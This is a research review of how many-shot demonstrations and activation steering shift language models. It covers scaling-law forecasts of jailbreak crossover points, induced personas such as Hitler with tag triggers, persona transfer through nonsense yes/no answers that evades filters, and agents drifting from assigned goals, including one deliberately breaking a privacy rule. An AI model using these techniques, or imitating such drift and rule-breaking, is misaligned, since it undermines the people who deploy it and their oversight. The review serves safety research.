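The researchers then fitted the laws to seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of yes/no personality questions and a set of harmful requests. The four laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Errors varied widely between tasks. For the largest Llama model, the Bayesian law's error was about 0.01 on the personality questions and 0.35 on the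 harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, one of the smallest models, the error on harmful requests was 1.2, larger than the average probability the law was supposed to match. The researchers also fitted the laws to complete curves rather than using them to make forecasts. The results show that the formula is flexible enough to describe models of very different sizes, at least on easy questions, but they do not show that data from a small model can predict the behaviour of a large one.

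Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training (the Base and Instruct versions). Post-training had reduced the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but the fitted probability of the unsafe task still rose to its maximum with enough demonstrations. They conclude that post-training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

Their own fitted values do not support so strong a conclusion:

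| Test | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The personality tests have two ceilings each because the researchers fitted answers with and without the trait together. If post-training changed only the prior, the efficiencies and ceilings would be the same in both versions, but they differ a great deal. The lower efficiency on the personality questions does not prove that the Instruct version learns more slowly, because learning speed also depends on $P_+$ and $P_-$. Some of the differences may also come from unstable fits, or from the Base version's performance getting worse in long prompts. The safer conclusion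 is that post-training lowered the starting probability of the unsafe behaviours but left the model able to learn them from its prompt.

### Adding steering to the formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the Bayesian account to activation steering, a second way of changing a model's behaviour. This method adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The researchers made each vector by taking the model's average activations on answers that show a trait and subtracting its average activations on answers that do not. They added $m$ times this vector at one layer, so a positive $m$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative $m$ pushes it away.

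Their law gives the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour against the default after $N$ demonstrations:

$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the log of the prior odds, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the demonstrations. An ideal Bayesian learner would count every demonstration equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Real models learn less from each additional demonstration. If the contribution of demonstration number $n$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, as in a power law, then adding up the contributions gives

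$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many demonstrations provide twice as much evidence. When $\alpha = 0$, there is no discount, and the formula reduces to the simple case from the beginning of this section, where $\gamma = \log 9$.

The term $a\,m$ does not depend on $N$, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior and demonstrations as evidence. This independence follows from a common assumption in interpretability research that a model represents how strongly a concept applies as a distance along some direction in its activations. Under this assumption, moving the activations a fixed distance along that direction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains.

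### The crossover point

The probability of the behaviour is the sigmoid of the log-odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log \text{odds}}}$$

(One equation in the paper has an extra minus sign in front of the log-odds. With the usual sigmoid, this would make the behaviour less likely with every demonstration, so readers should ignore it.)

The demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default when the log-odds pass zero. Setting them to zero gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -(a\,m + b)$, and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

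$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose that $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. Without steering, the crossover point is $4^2 = 16$ demonstrations. Steering towards the behaviour with $m = 1$ lowers it to $3^2 = 9$, and steering away with $m = -1$ raises it to $5^2 = 25$. These are the probabilities of the behaviour on either side of the crossover:

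| Demonstrations | $m = -1$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The crossover point is not a safety limit. Without steering, the model in this example shows the behaviour in 12% of its answers after 4 demonstrations, a quarter of the way to the crossover. For a dangerous behaviour, a developer would want to know when the probability passes a much lower level, such as 1%. The same formula can predict this if the target log-odds is $\log(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$ instead of zero. The example model is above 1% even with no demonstrations.

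The example also shows that a fixed amount of steering shifts the crossover by more demonstrations when the crossover is already late. Moving from $m = 1$ to $m = 0$ adds 7 demonstrations, and moving from $m = 0$ to $m = -1$ adds 9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, evidence accumulates much more slowly, and the three crossover points become 81, 256 and 625.

### How accurate the predictions were

Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All three models had been post-trained. They used five sets of yes/no questions from the same collection that Arora and colleagues used. Three sets concern psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concern nihilistic beliefs, such as that life has no meaning. For each combination of 25 prompt lengths (0 to 128 demonstrations) and 29 steering strengths, they averaged the model's probability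 over 100 randomly chosen prompts. They then fitted the four constants separately for each model and set of questions.

The law described the results well. Its predictions for data left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 on average with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. As the law implies, steering mostly shifted the learning curves left or right, and the effects of steering and demonstrations added up in log-odds.

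However, the researchers held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths. They removed about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths from data on the others, at every prompt length up to 128. This is a good test of whether steering and demonstrations combine as the formula implies, but not of whether someone who has seen the model's behaviour with only 10 demonstrations could predict it with 100. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since predictions that were all exactly double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

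The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which gave a correlation of 0.98 and adopted the traits after only a few demonstrations, often sooner than the smaller models did. This is consistent with larger models being easier to influence, but it is only one larger model, and a higher prior could explain the result as well as faster learning could. A task with flipped sentiment labels gave a correlation of 0.96, although it has three possible answers instead of two and required many more demonstrations. For harmless traits that the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

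Steering follows the formula only within limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was regular for strengths between about −3 and 3 on the three harmful traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the nihilistic beliefs. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50% whatever the prompt contained, which suggests that the model was no longer responding sensibly to the question. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports a similar pattern in next-word predictions, where the probability of words related to a concept first rises with steering strength and then falls. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering had no clear effect on some models, including a small one from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. They acknowledge as limitations that they used only one method of making steering vectors and focused on two-way choices.

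### Do the models actually reason like Bayesians?

A formula can fit a model's behaviour without describing what happens inside it. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because laws without a Bayesian basis fit equally well. Other experiments give direct evidence against a strict Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes tests from 2024 in which language models violated this condition on several artificial tasks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites further findings that models weight the same evidence differently depending on where it appears in the prompt, and that they behave like Bayesians only on average over different orderings of the evidence.

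Bigelow and colleagues found that their law fits averages better than individual results. A crossover point of 16 demonstrations therefore means that the average probability reaches 50% at 16. A model could switch well before that with a particular selection and order of demonstrations.

Whether the model reasons before it answers may matter too. Filbry and colleagues told several models the prior probability of each type of fictional protein and exactly how likely each type was to produce each test result. They then showed the models the results of up to six tests and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning, all the models strayed far from the correct values. By the end, they gave the true type a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own tests. With reasoning, recent models came close to the correct values, and Gemma 4 31B did as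 well as the ideal Bayesian.

Instructions can also affect the prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how many demonstrations an instruction is worth. Models were given numbers drawn at random around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and had to predict the next one. Some prompts also included a sentence saying that the hidden average was near a given value, with a standard deviation of 10. Precision is one over the variance, so this sentence is as precise as $60^2/10^2 = 36$ demonstrations. For an ideal Bayesian, it had the same effect as 34.6 extra demonstrations. Without reasoning, every model gained less than a third of that. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gained about as much as the ideal Bayesian.

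When the prompt warned that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, the sentence's value to an ideal Bayesian fell to 5.0 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched this value with reasoning, but without reasoning they gained the equivalent of only about 1 demonstration. So an instruction that the demonstrations might contradict is worth much less than one that is certainly true, and models that answer without reasoning make poor use of both.

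These results come from number puzzles and may not carry over to instructions about harmful behaviour. But they suggest that a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a reasoning mode could both move the crossover point. Arora et al. and Bigelow et al. measured the probabilities of immediate answers, so their fitted values may not apply to the same model when it reasons before answering.

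### What data a forecast needs

The laws differ in what they predict and in what they assume about very long prompts:

| | Power law | Arora and colleagues | Bigelow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantity | NLL of a stated answer | Probability of a stated answer | Log-odds of the behaviour against the default |
| Constants to fit | Starting level, exponent, floor | Prior, two answer probabilities, efficiency | Prior odds, strength and discount of the evidence, effect of steering |
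| Limit for very long prompts | Set by the floor | Set by $P_+$ | 100%, if $\alpha < 1$ |

The difference in the last row can determine whether a law predicts any change in behaviour. In Bigelow and colleagues' law, the evidence grows without limit as long as $\alpha$ is below 1, so a long enough prompt overcomes any prior. This is an assumption of the formula, and experiments with up to 128 demonstrations on easy questions cannot confirm it for every behaviour. Arora and colleagues' law allows a lower ceiling. Their fit for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests has a ceiling of 0.39, which implies that the measured answer never becomes more likely than not. A model that complied with more than a third of harmful requests would still concern its developer, but 0.39 is not a compliance rate, because the researchers measured only the probability that an answer begins with "Here is how".

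Short prompts alone are unlikely to give a reliable crossover point. In the earlier example, with $b = -4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the curves for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ are identical at 0 and 1 demonstrations. At 4, they give probabilities of 11.9% and 9.5%, a difference too small for a developer to detect with 100 sampled answers. But their crossover points are 16 and 32 demonstrations. A small error in estimating $\alpha$, which sets how quickly the effect of additional demonstrations diminishes, can therefore double the forecast.

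A useful forecast therefore needs measurements over a wide range of prompt lengths, preferably up to the steep part of the curve. It needs token probabilities instead of counts of answers, and many random selections of demonstrations at each length. The measurements must come from the model version the developer plans to release, with the same system prompt and reasoning setting. Each behaviour needs its own fit, since the constants varied between models and sets of questions. Even then, the forecast would cover only prompts like the tested ones. Dai and Patel's results, for example, suggest that mixing in ordinary demonstrations could move the crossover point in some models.

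Steering might let developers do this with less computation, since they have access to their model's activations. A model steered towards a behaviour reaches the crossover with fewer demonstrations, so developers could use short prompts to measure whole curves at several positive steering strengths, then use the formula to estimate the curve without steering. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this. When they left out the results for an unsteered model, they still fitted the formula to results at slightly negative and slightly positive strengths.

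Each of these fits applies to a single model, so none can predict the number of examples at which a larger model will switch before someone has built and tested it. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) comes closer for ordinary tasks. It uses 12 models based on Llama 2 to fit one formula that predicts performance from training compute and prompt length. Performance rose quickly with the first few demonstrations and then levelled off, and extra demonstrations helped more with arithmetic than with translation or common-sense questions. A similar formula for harmful behaviour would also have to include post-training, which can change the prior without changing compute.

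## Can examples change a model's persona, beliefs or goals?

Bigelow and colleagues can predict quite accurately when a model will start to answer yes/no questions as a psychopath would, but such answers could mean several things. The model might be continuing a pattern, playing a part, or following values that would also affect what it does as an agent with tools and a job. Studies in this area use the words "persona", "belief" and "goal" loosely, so it helps to separate four kinds of change:

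| Change | What the model does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in a demonstrated style | Imitates the tone, format or slant of the demonstrations | The change appears in answers to similar questions |
| Playing a character | Answers as a particular person would | The change extends to topics the prompt never mentioned, and fits that person |
| Reporting changed beliefs | Gives a different answer to a question about facts or values | The answer differs before and after. For more than a change in wording, the model must also defend the new answer and reason from it |
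| Pursuing a different goal | Chooses actions that serve another end | The model repeatedly acts against its assigned goal although it understands that goal and is able to pursue it |

A model can show one of these changes without the others. It might claim to be a historical figure and still treat that person's false beliefs as false, or state the right goal but buy shares that don't serve it. "Belief" here is shorthand for patterns in a model's answers, reasoning and activations, and does not imply that a model believes things as a person does.

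### Harmless facts about Hitler

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of facts can change how it answers questions far outside their topic. For example, a model trained on archaic bird names may start to answer like someone from the 19th century. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts in a prompt could have the same effect without training.

Their prompts contained questions and answers in which someone describes Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify him on its own. The researchers then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations with the same facts, asked it unrelated questions. A second model judged whether the stated identity matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100, where lower means more harmful.

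Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler more often as the number of facts grew. The share of such answers followed an S-shaped curve, with the crossover at about 6 facts, and was close to 100% by 15. The model's alignment score fell over the same range. Imitation of style can't easily explain this drop, because the facts contained no moral or political views. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell much less than Llama's, to between 70 and 80.

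It is unclear how far Llama's alignment score fell. For the main experiment, the researchers report a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts. When they later compare sets of questions, they report a fall from about 92 to about 53 on their five "primary" questions. Both figures appear to be averages over the same five questions, since the main experiment collected 100 answers by asking each question 20 times. The researchers do not explain the difference, which might come from a separate run. On a broader set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science and AI, the score fell only from about 91 to about 74. A Hitler persona made little difference to the answers to many of those questions.

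The persona could also depend on a trigger. In another experiment, half the demonstrations were facts about Hitler wrapped in a formatting tag, and half were ordinary AI assistant answers without the tag. Llama identified itself as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the final question had the tag, and stayed closer to its normal behaviour when the question did not. When the researchers tagged the assistant's answers instead, the effect reversed. The model had learned from its prompt when to use each persona, so a test without the tag could miss most of the change.

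Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names left the persona essentially unchanged with up to 90 demonstrations, although fine-tuning on the same data changes it. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only evoke a character that is already well represented in the training data. This is plausible, and their results for other characters fit it loosely. With 32 facts about US presidents, models gave president-like answers 40–60% of the time. Facts about the Terminator, a killer in one film and a protector in the next, led Llama to give "evil" answers about 30% of the time when the question was set in the year of the first film. GPT-4.1 was much more susceptible to this character, giving such answers about 44% of the time after a single fact, even though it had been more resistant than Llama to the Hitler persona.

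### Other characters

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with 44 characters, using a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters (Gemma 3 according to the main text, Gemma 2 according to the appendix). With 32 facts, the model adopted the identity of harmful characters, such as Stalin and Voldemort, 93% of the time, and that of benign ones, such as Marie Curie and Gandhi, 97% of the time. The average alignment score was 11 for the harmful characters and 90 for the benign ones. The low score depends on who the character is, not on the long prompt or the adoption of a persona, because the benign characters involved both.

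The score for each character rests on only six answers, three to each of two questions. One question was what the model would do as ruler of the world, which invites an answer in character. Giving a character's identity more often also did not always mean a lower alignment score. With facts about Hitler, the model gave his identity in half of its answers and scored 0 on alignment, while with facts about Genghis Khan it gave his identity in 83% of answers and scored 58.

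The crossover at 6 facts seems unusually early. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method and the same Llama model with 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Machiavelli and several invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona in 10% of answers with 6 facts, 25% with 10 and 50% with 32. The rates varied widely between personas. Some famous people reached 80–100%, while more obscure ones stayed at 0%, so a crossover point calculated from the average would describe hardly any of them.

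### The role-play objection

A reader tried to reproduce Berczi and colleagues' results with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 facts, and got answers that treated the prompt as a puzzle. They included remarks that someone seemed to be piecing together a profile of a person, and descriptions of the probable views of "the individual in question". The reader's prompts differed from the original ones in putting all the facts in one message. But the answers suggested that the model was inferring what the user wanted and answering to fit, which would make the result a kind of implicit instruction-following.

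Berczi and colleagues largely agreed, replying that they had seen the same behaviour and that persona induction through the prompt "is largely role-play". They still consider it a real change of persona because many models also take on the character's typical behaviour. They also report some answers in which the model showed no awareness of playing a part.

Given this concession, the experiment is not evidence that half a dozen facts give a model Hitler's values. Role-play can still do harm, because a user receives the same harmful answer whether or not the model is acting. Anthropic's "persona selection model" also blurs the line between a model's real character and a role. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, so the normal assistant is a character too. The important practical questions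 are how far the new character's influence extends and how easily the model drops it.

### What the model treats as true

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a persona changes more than a model's words. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, one statement of the first kind was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, which his contemporaries believed. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. If the model had taken on Darwin's beliefs, the probe should rate the aether statement as more true than before.

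With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, probe scores for the persona's false beliefs did not move towards those of true statements. At one of the layers examined in Llama 3.3 70B, the average score fell by 0.50 for falsehoods the persona would have believed and by 1.38 for those it would have rejected. This gap of 0.88 shrank to 0.67 with facts from the other personas' biographies and to about 0.35 with encyclopaedia facts, so much of it was not specific to the person. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

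A second test looked at behaviour. The researchers put one of the persona's false beliefs into the model's previous answer, then asked the model whether it was sure. A Llama model fine-tuned to speak as the persona defended the claim only 14% of the time, and often withdrew it while staying in character. Models that got their persona from the prompt defended such claims even less often.

Other kinds of training had much stronger effects, so the tests can detect a deeper change. After fine-tuning on harmful data that made its behaviour broadly worse, Llama defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. With a more intensive form of character training, it defended 62% of the persona's false beliefs.

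This evidence has two weaknesses. A truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. The facts also produced the intended persona only half the time, which could explain part of their weak effect on beliefs. It cannot explain all of it, because a system prompt describing the persona produced the right identity 100% of the time and also had little effect on the model's representation of truth. On balance, the study is good evidence that a persona from the prompt is usually a role the model plays, at least in these two models.

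A persona that comes from the prompt disappears when the prompt is removed, but Berczi and colleagues also found that one from training can become harder to counteract with examples as training continues. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt to counteract the persona. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes.

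### Passing on a persona through yes and no

Role-play at the user's request is a less natural explanation when nothing in the prompt describes a person. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, gave models a series of nonsensical, harmless questions with "Yes" or "No" answers. The answers carried information about an earlier persona, and the models then acted on that persona when answering questions about safety, which were unrelated in meaning to the nonsensical ones.

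Each answer provides only one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities. The questions were identical for every persona and only the answers differed, so the effect must come from the pattern of answers. Feng and Radmard attribute it to models' tendency to stay consistent with behaviour already in their context. The result concerns what models say about safety, not what they represent as true or how they would act over a long task. But it suggests that a filter for harmful content could miss this kind of influence, since the demonstrations contained nothing harmful.

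### Opinions after debate and reading

Ordinary use can also change a model's answers, without any demonstrations or biographical facts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a long task, then asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, and in a third it did its own online research about them. The researchers also measured actions by having the models choose what to do or which tool to use, with another model judging which position the choice implied. These are the shares of cases in which the position changed:

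| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: action | Reading: stated | Reading: action | Research: stated | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
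| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

The paper's abstract describes changes in action and stated belief as aligned, but its main text calls them partly misaligned, and the table supports the main text. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in only 1.7% of cases but its choice of action in 9.9%. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions far more often than its statements, and DeepSeek V3.1 did the opposite. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether its behavior has changed.

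A change of position after a debate may be reasonable, because the models were given new arguments and the researchers had chosen safety questions on which models already disagreed. The changes after reading are more troubling, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. The study compares answers before and after each task, without a control group of models that read something irrelevant, so part of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But random variation would not explain why stated opinions tended to move towards the politics of the text after reading.

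Specific arguments in the texts do not seem to explain the effect either. Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic from a few conservative texts, and Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time on the ten topics in this smaller test. When they removed the same number of sentences from progressive texts, it changed its position 53% of the time, and the results showed no consistent pattern overall. They conclude that the general framing of a long text matters more than what it says about a given issue, but they acknowledge that their measure of relatedness is crude.

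### Goals in simulated jobs

A change in a model's goals would be the most consequential. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Technical Report* by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles favoured another, such as profit. No investment could serve both goals, so the model's purchases showed which one it was following.

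The researchers scored drift as the drop in the fraction of the budget invested in the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If a model invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that told the model to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions reduced drift substantially.

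Drift was harder to prevent in a second experiment, where the model first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few shares it already held.

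Arike and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier actions work like demonstrations. They replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's responses with random strings. The models performed worse as the number of random responses grew, which suggests that they were imitating their own history. Most of the correlations between this imitation and the original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

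Newer models resist the pressure but can still inherit drift from another model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these showed practically no drift over 30 steps. They then took over from GPT-4o mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so. All the models in the pressure test inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have given different results.

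Some of this drift is probably not a change of goal. In the harder version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing holdings and the same models had recovered fully in other tests. But the models may have been pursuing the right goal and left the work incomplete. Most of them recovered almost completely in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in the right order.

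Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the only examples were the model's own earlier actions. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. So fifteen examples of a model's own actions can outweigh its current instructions, though it is hard to tell whether the model detected the new instructions at all.

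Models can also drift towards the values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a rule and 12 programming tasks in random order, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule that favoured speed over security but broke it in every run by the ninth task, while it hardly drifted from a rule that favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke rules that conflicted with privacy or security much more readily than rules that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, deliberately broke a rule that protected users' privacy.

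The comments were arguments rather than demonstrations, so this study provides little evidence about how models learn from examples. It does show that a model can depart from its assigned goal without becoming less safe. A model that refuses to leave passwords in its code has disobeyed its instructions, but many people would prefer that outcome. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that researchers still have no accepted criterion for deciding when an agent's goal has drifted, and describes the proposed measures as early and non-standardised.

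### Are larger models easier to shift?

Berczi and colleagues compared three open models. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the Hitler persona fastest, followed by Qwen3 Next 80B, and GPT-OSS 120B, which has the most parameters, was the most resistant. This is weak evidence that size protects a model, because the three come from different developers, who trained them differently. Dai and Patel suspected that OpenAI had trained the smaller GPT-OSS model to withstand harmful demonstrations. The size ranking also depends on which parameters are counted. Llama uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5 billion and Qwen3 Next about 3 billion. By that measure, the largest model was the easiest to change and the second largest was the hardest, so resistance did not consistently rise or fall with size.

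*The malleable mind* (2026), the lead author's summary of the belief study on AIhub, makes the opposite claim, that more capable models often shift more. (It describes the political texts as training data, but the texts were only included in the models' prompts.) The claim is reasonable, since a model that makes better use of a long text should also be more affected by it, but the results only partly support it. GPT-5 changed its stated position most often in debates, but after reading texts, it changed less than Claude Sonnet 4 and about half as much as Grok 4. These models also come from different families, and most of their developers have not published their sizes.

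Comparisons within one developer's models are more informative, and in the fund experiment the more capable model drifted more in one condition and less in another. When the system prompt only stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. When the models had to return to an earlier goal, Sonnet drifted less than Haiku, and GPT-4o mini drifted the most of the four. The more capable models also responded more to a stronger prompt. Greater sensitivity to context could explain both results, because it would make a model respond more to emailed arguments against its goal and to instructions that reinforce it.

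Larger models do seem to be somewhat better at following a persona that someone has deliberately assigned:

- In *Persona Lenses* (2026), opposite personas made more difference to how a model viewed web pages as its size increased. On pages about sport, the difference rose from 0.076 with 4 billion parameters to 0.296 with 32 billion. About 70% of the larger model's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the topics, so much of it may come from matching words.
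- *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned personas faded during long conversations, but that larger models in the same family kept them better.
- *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) includes a test of role-play from demonstrations, in which Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 2.44 on average and the version with 14 billion scored 2.64.

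These studies measure how well a model plays a part the user wants it to play, not how easily it loses its normal persona. A larger model might be better at keeping both the assigned part and its normal persona. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that size alone did not reliably make models more robust to irrelevant details in a persona, although larger models may adapt better to personas that suit the task.

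A direct test would take several sizes of one model family with the same post-training, give them the same harmless biographies, and separately measure what identity they state, whether they defend false claims, and how they act. No well-known study has done this, so there is no good basis yet for saying that larger models are generally easier or harder to shift.

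## How well do training and prompt-based defences work?

Developers can train a model to resist harmful demonstrations, or they can change the prompt before it reaches the model. Researchers report that both approaches greatly reduce harmful answers. But a defence that works against 50 demonstrations may fail against 500, so its success rate at one prompt length is weak evidence of how well it works at others.

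### Delaying a change or preventing it

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic judge a defence by its effect on their power law, $\text{NLL} = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$. Raising the intercept, $C$, only delays the effect of the demonstrations, while reducing the exponent, $\alpha$, to zero stops that effect from accumulating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended model has $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. One defence doubles $C$ and another cuts $\alpha$ to 0.1. These are the NLLs of the harmful answer:

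| Demonstrations | No defence | $C$ doubled | $\alpha$ cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 4.4 |

Doubling the intercept protects better than lowering the exponent when there are up to 5 demonstrations, but worse when there are 6 or more. At 4,096 demonstrations, the probability of the harmful answer is 73% with the doubled intercept and 1.3% with the lower exponent. Someone who tested only very short prompts would therefore choose the wrong defence for a model that accepts long prompts.

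Raising the intercept still helps, especially if the exponent is small. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 1,024 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that such a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window. Developers could also shorten the window, but this would make the model less useful.

### Training against many-shot prompts

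Anil and colleagues (2024) first tested ordinary post-training. They tracked the NLL of insults during supervised fine-tuning, and of both insults and deceptive answers during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training continued, but the exponent did not fall. More training of the same kind would therefore only increase the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that post-training lowers the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but leaves the model able to learn it from a prompt.

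(One figure caption in the paper states that training decreased the intercept. This must be a mistake. The text and the plots show an increase, and a lower NLL would have made the harmful answers more likely.)

Reinforcement learning can also change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words, which could raise the NLL without making the model safer. The researchers checked this by rescaling the probabilities and found that this effect could explain only a small part of the increase.

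The researchers then trained models on many-shot prompts. Each training prompt contained one to ten demonstrations and ended with a good answer. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, and the training covered all eight combinations. After about a billion tokens of supervised training, the researchers tested the models on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept for harmful answers had risen again, but the exponent was largely unchanged.

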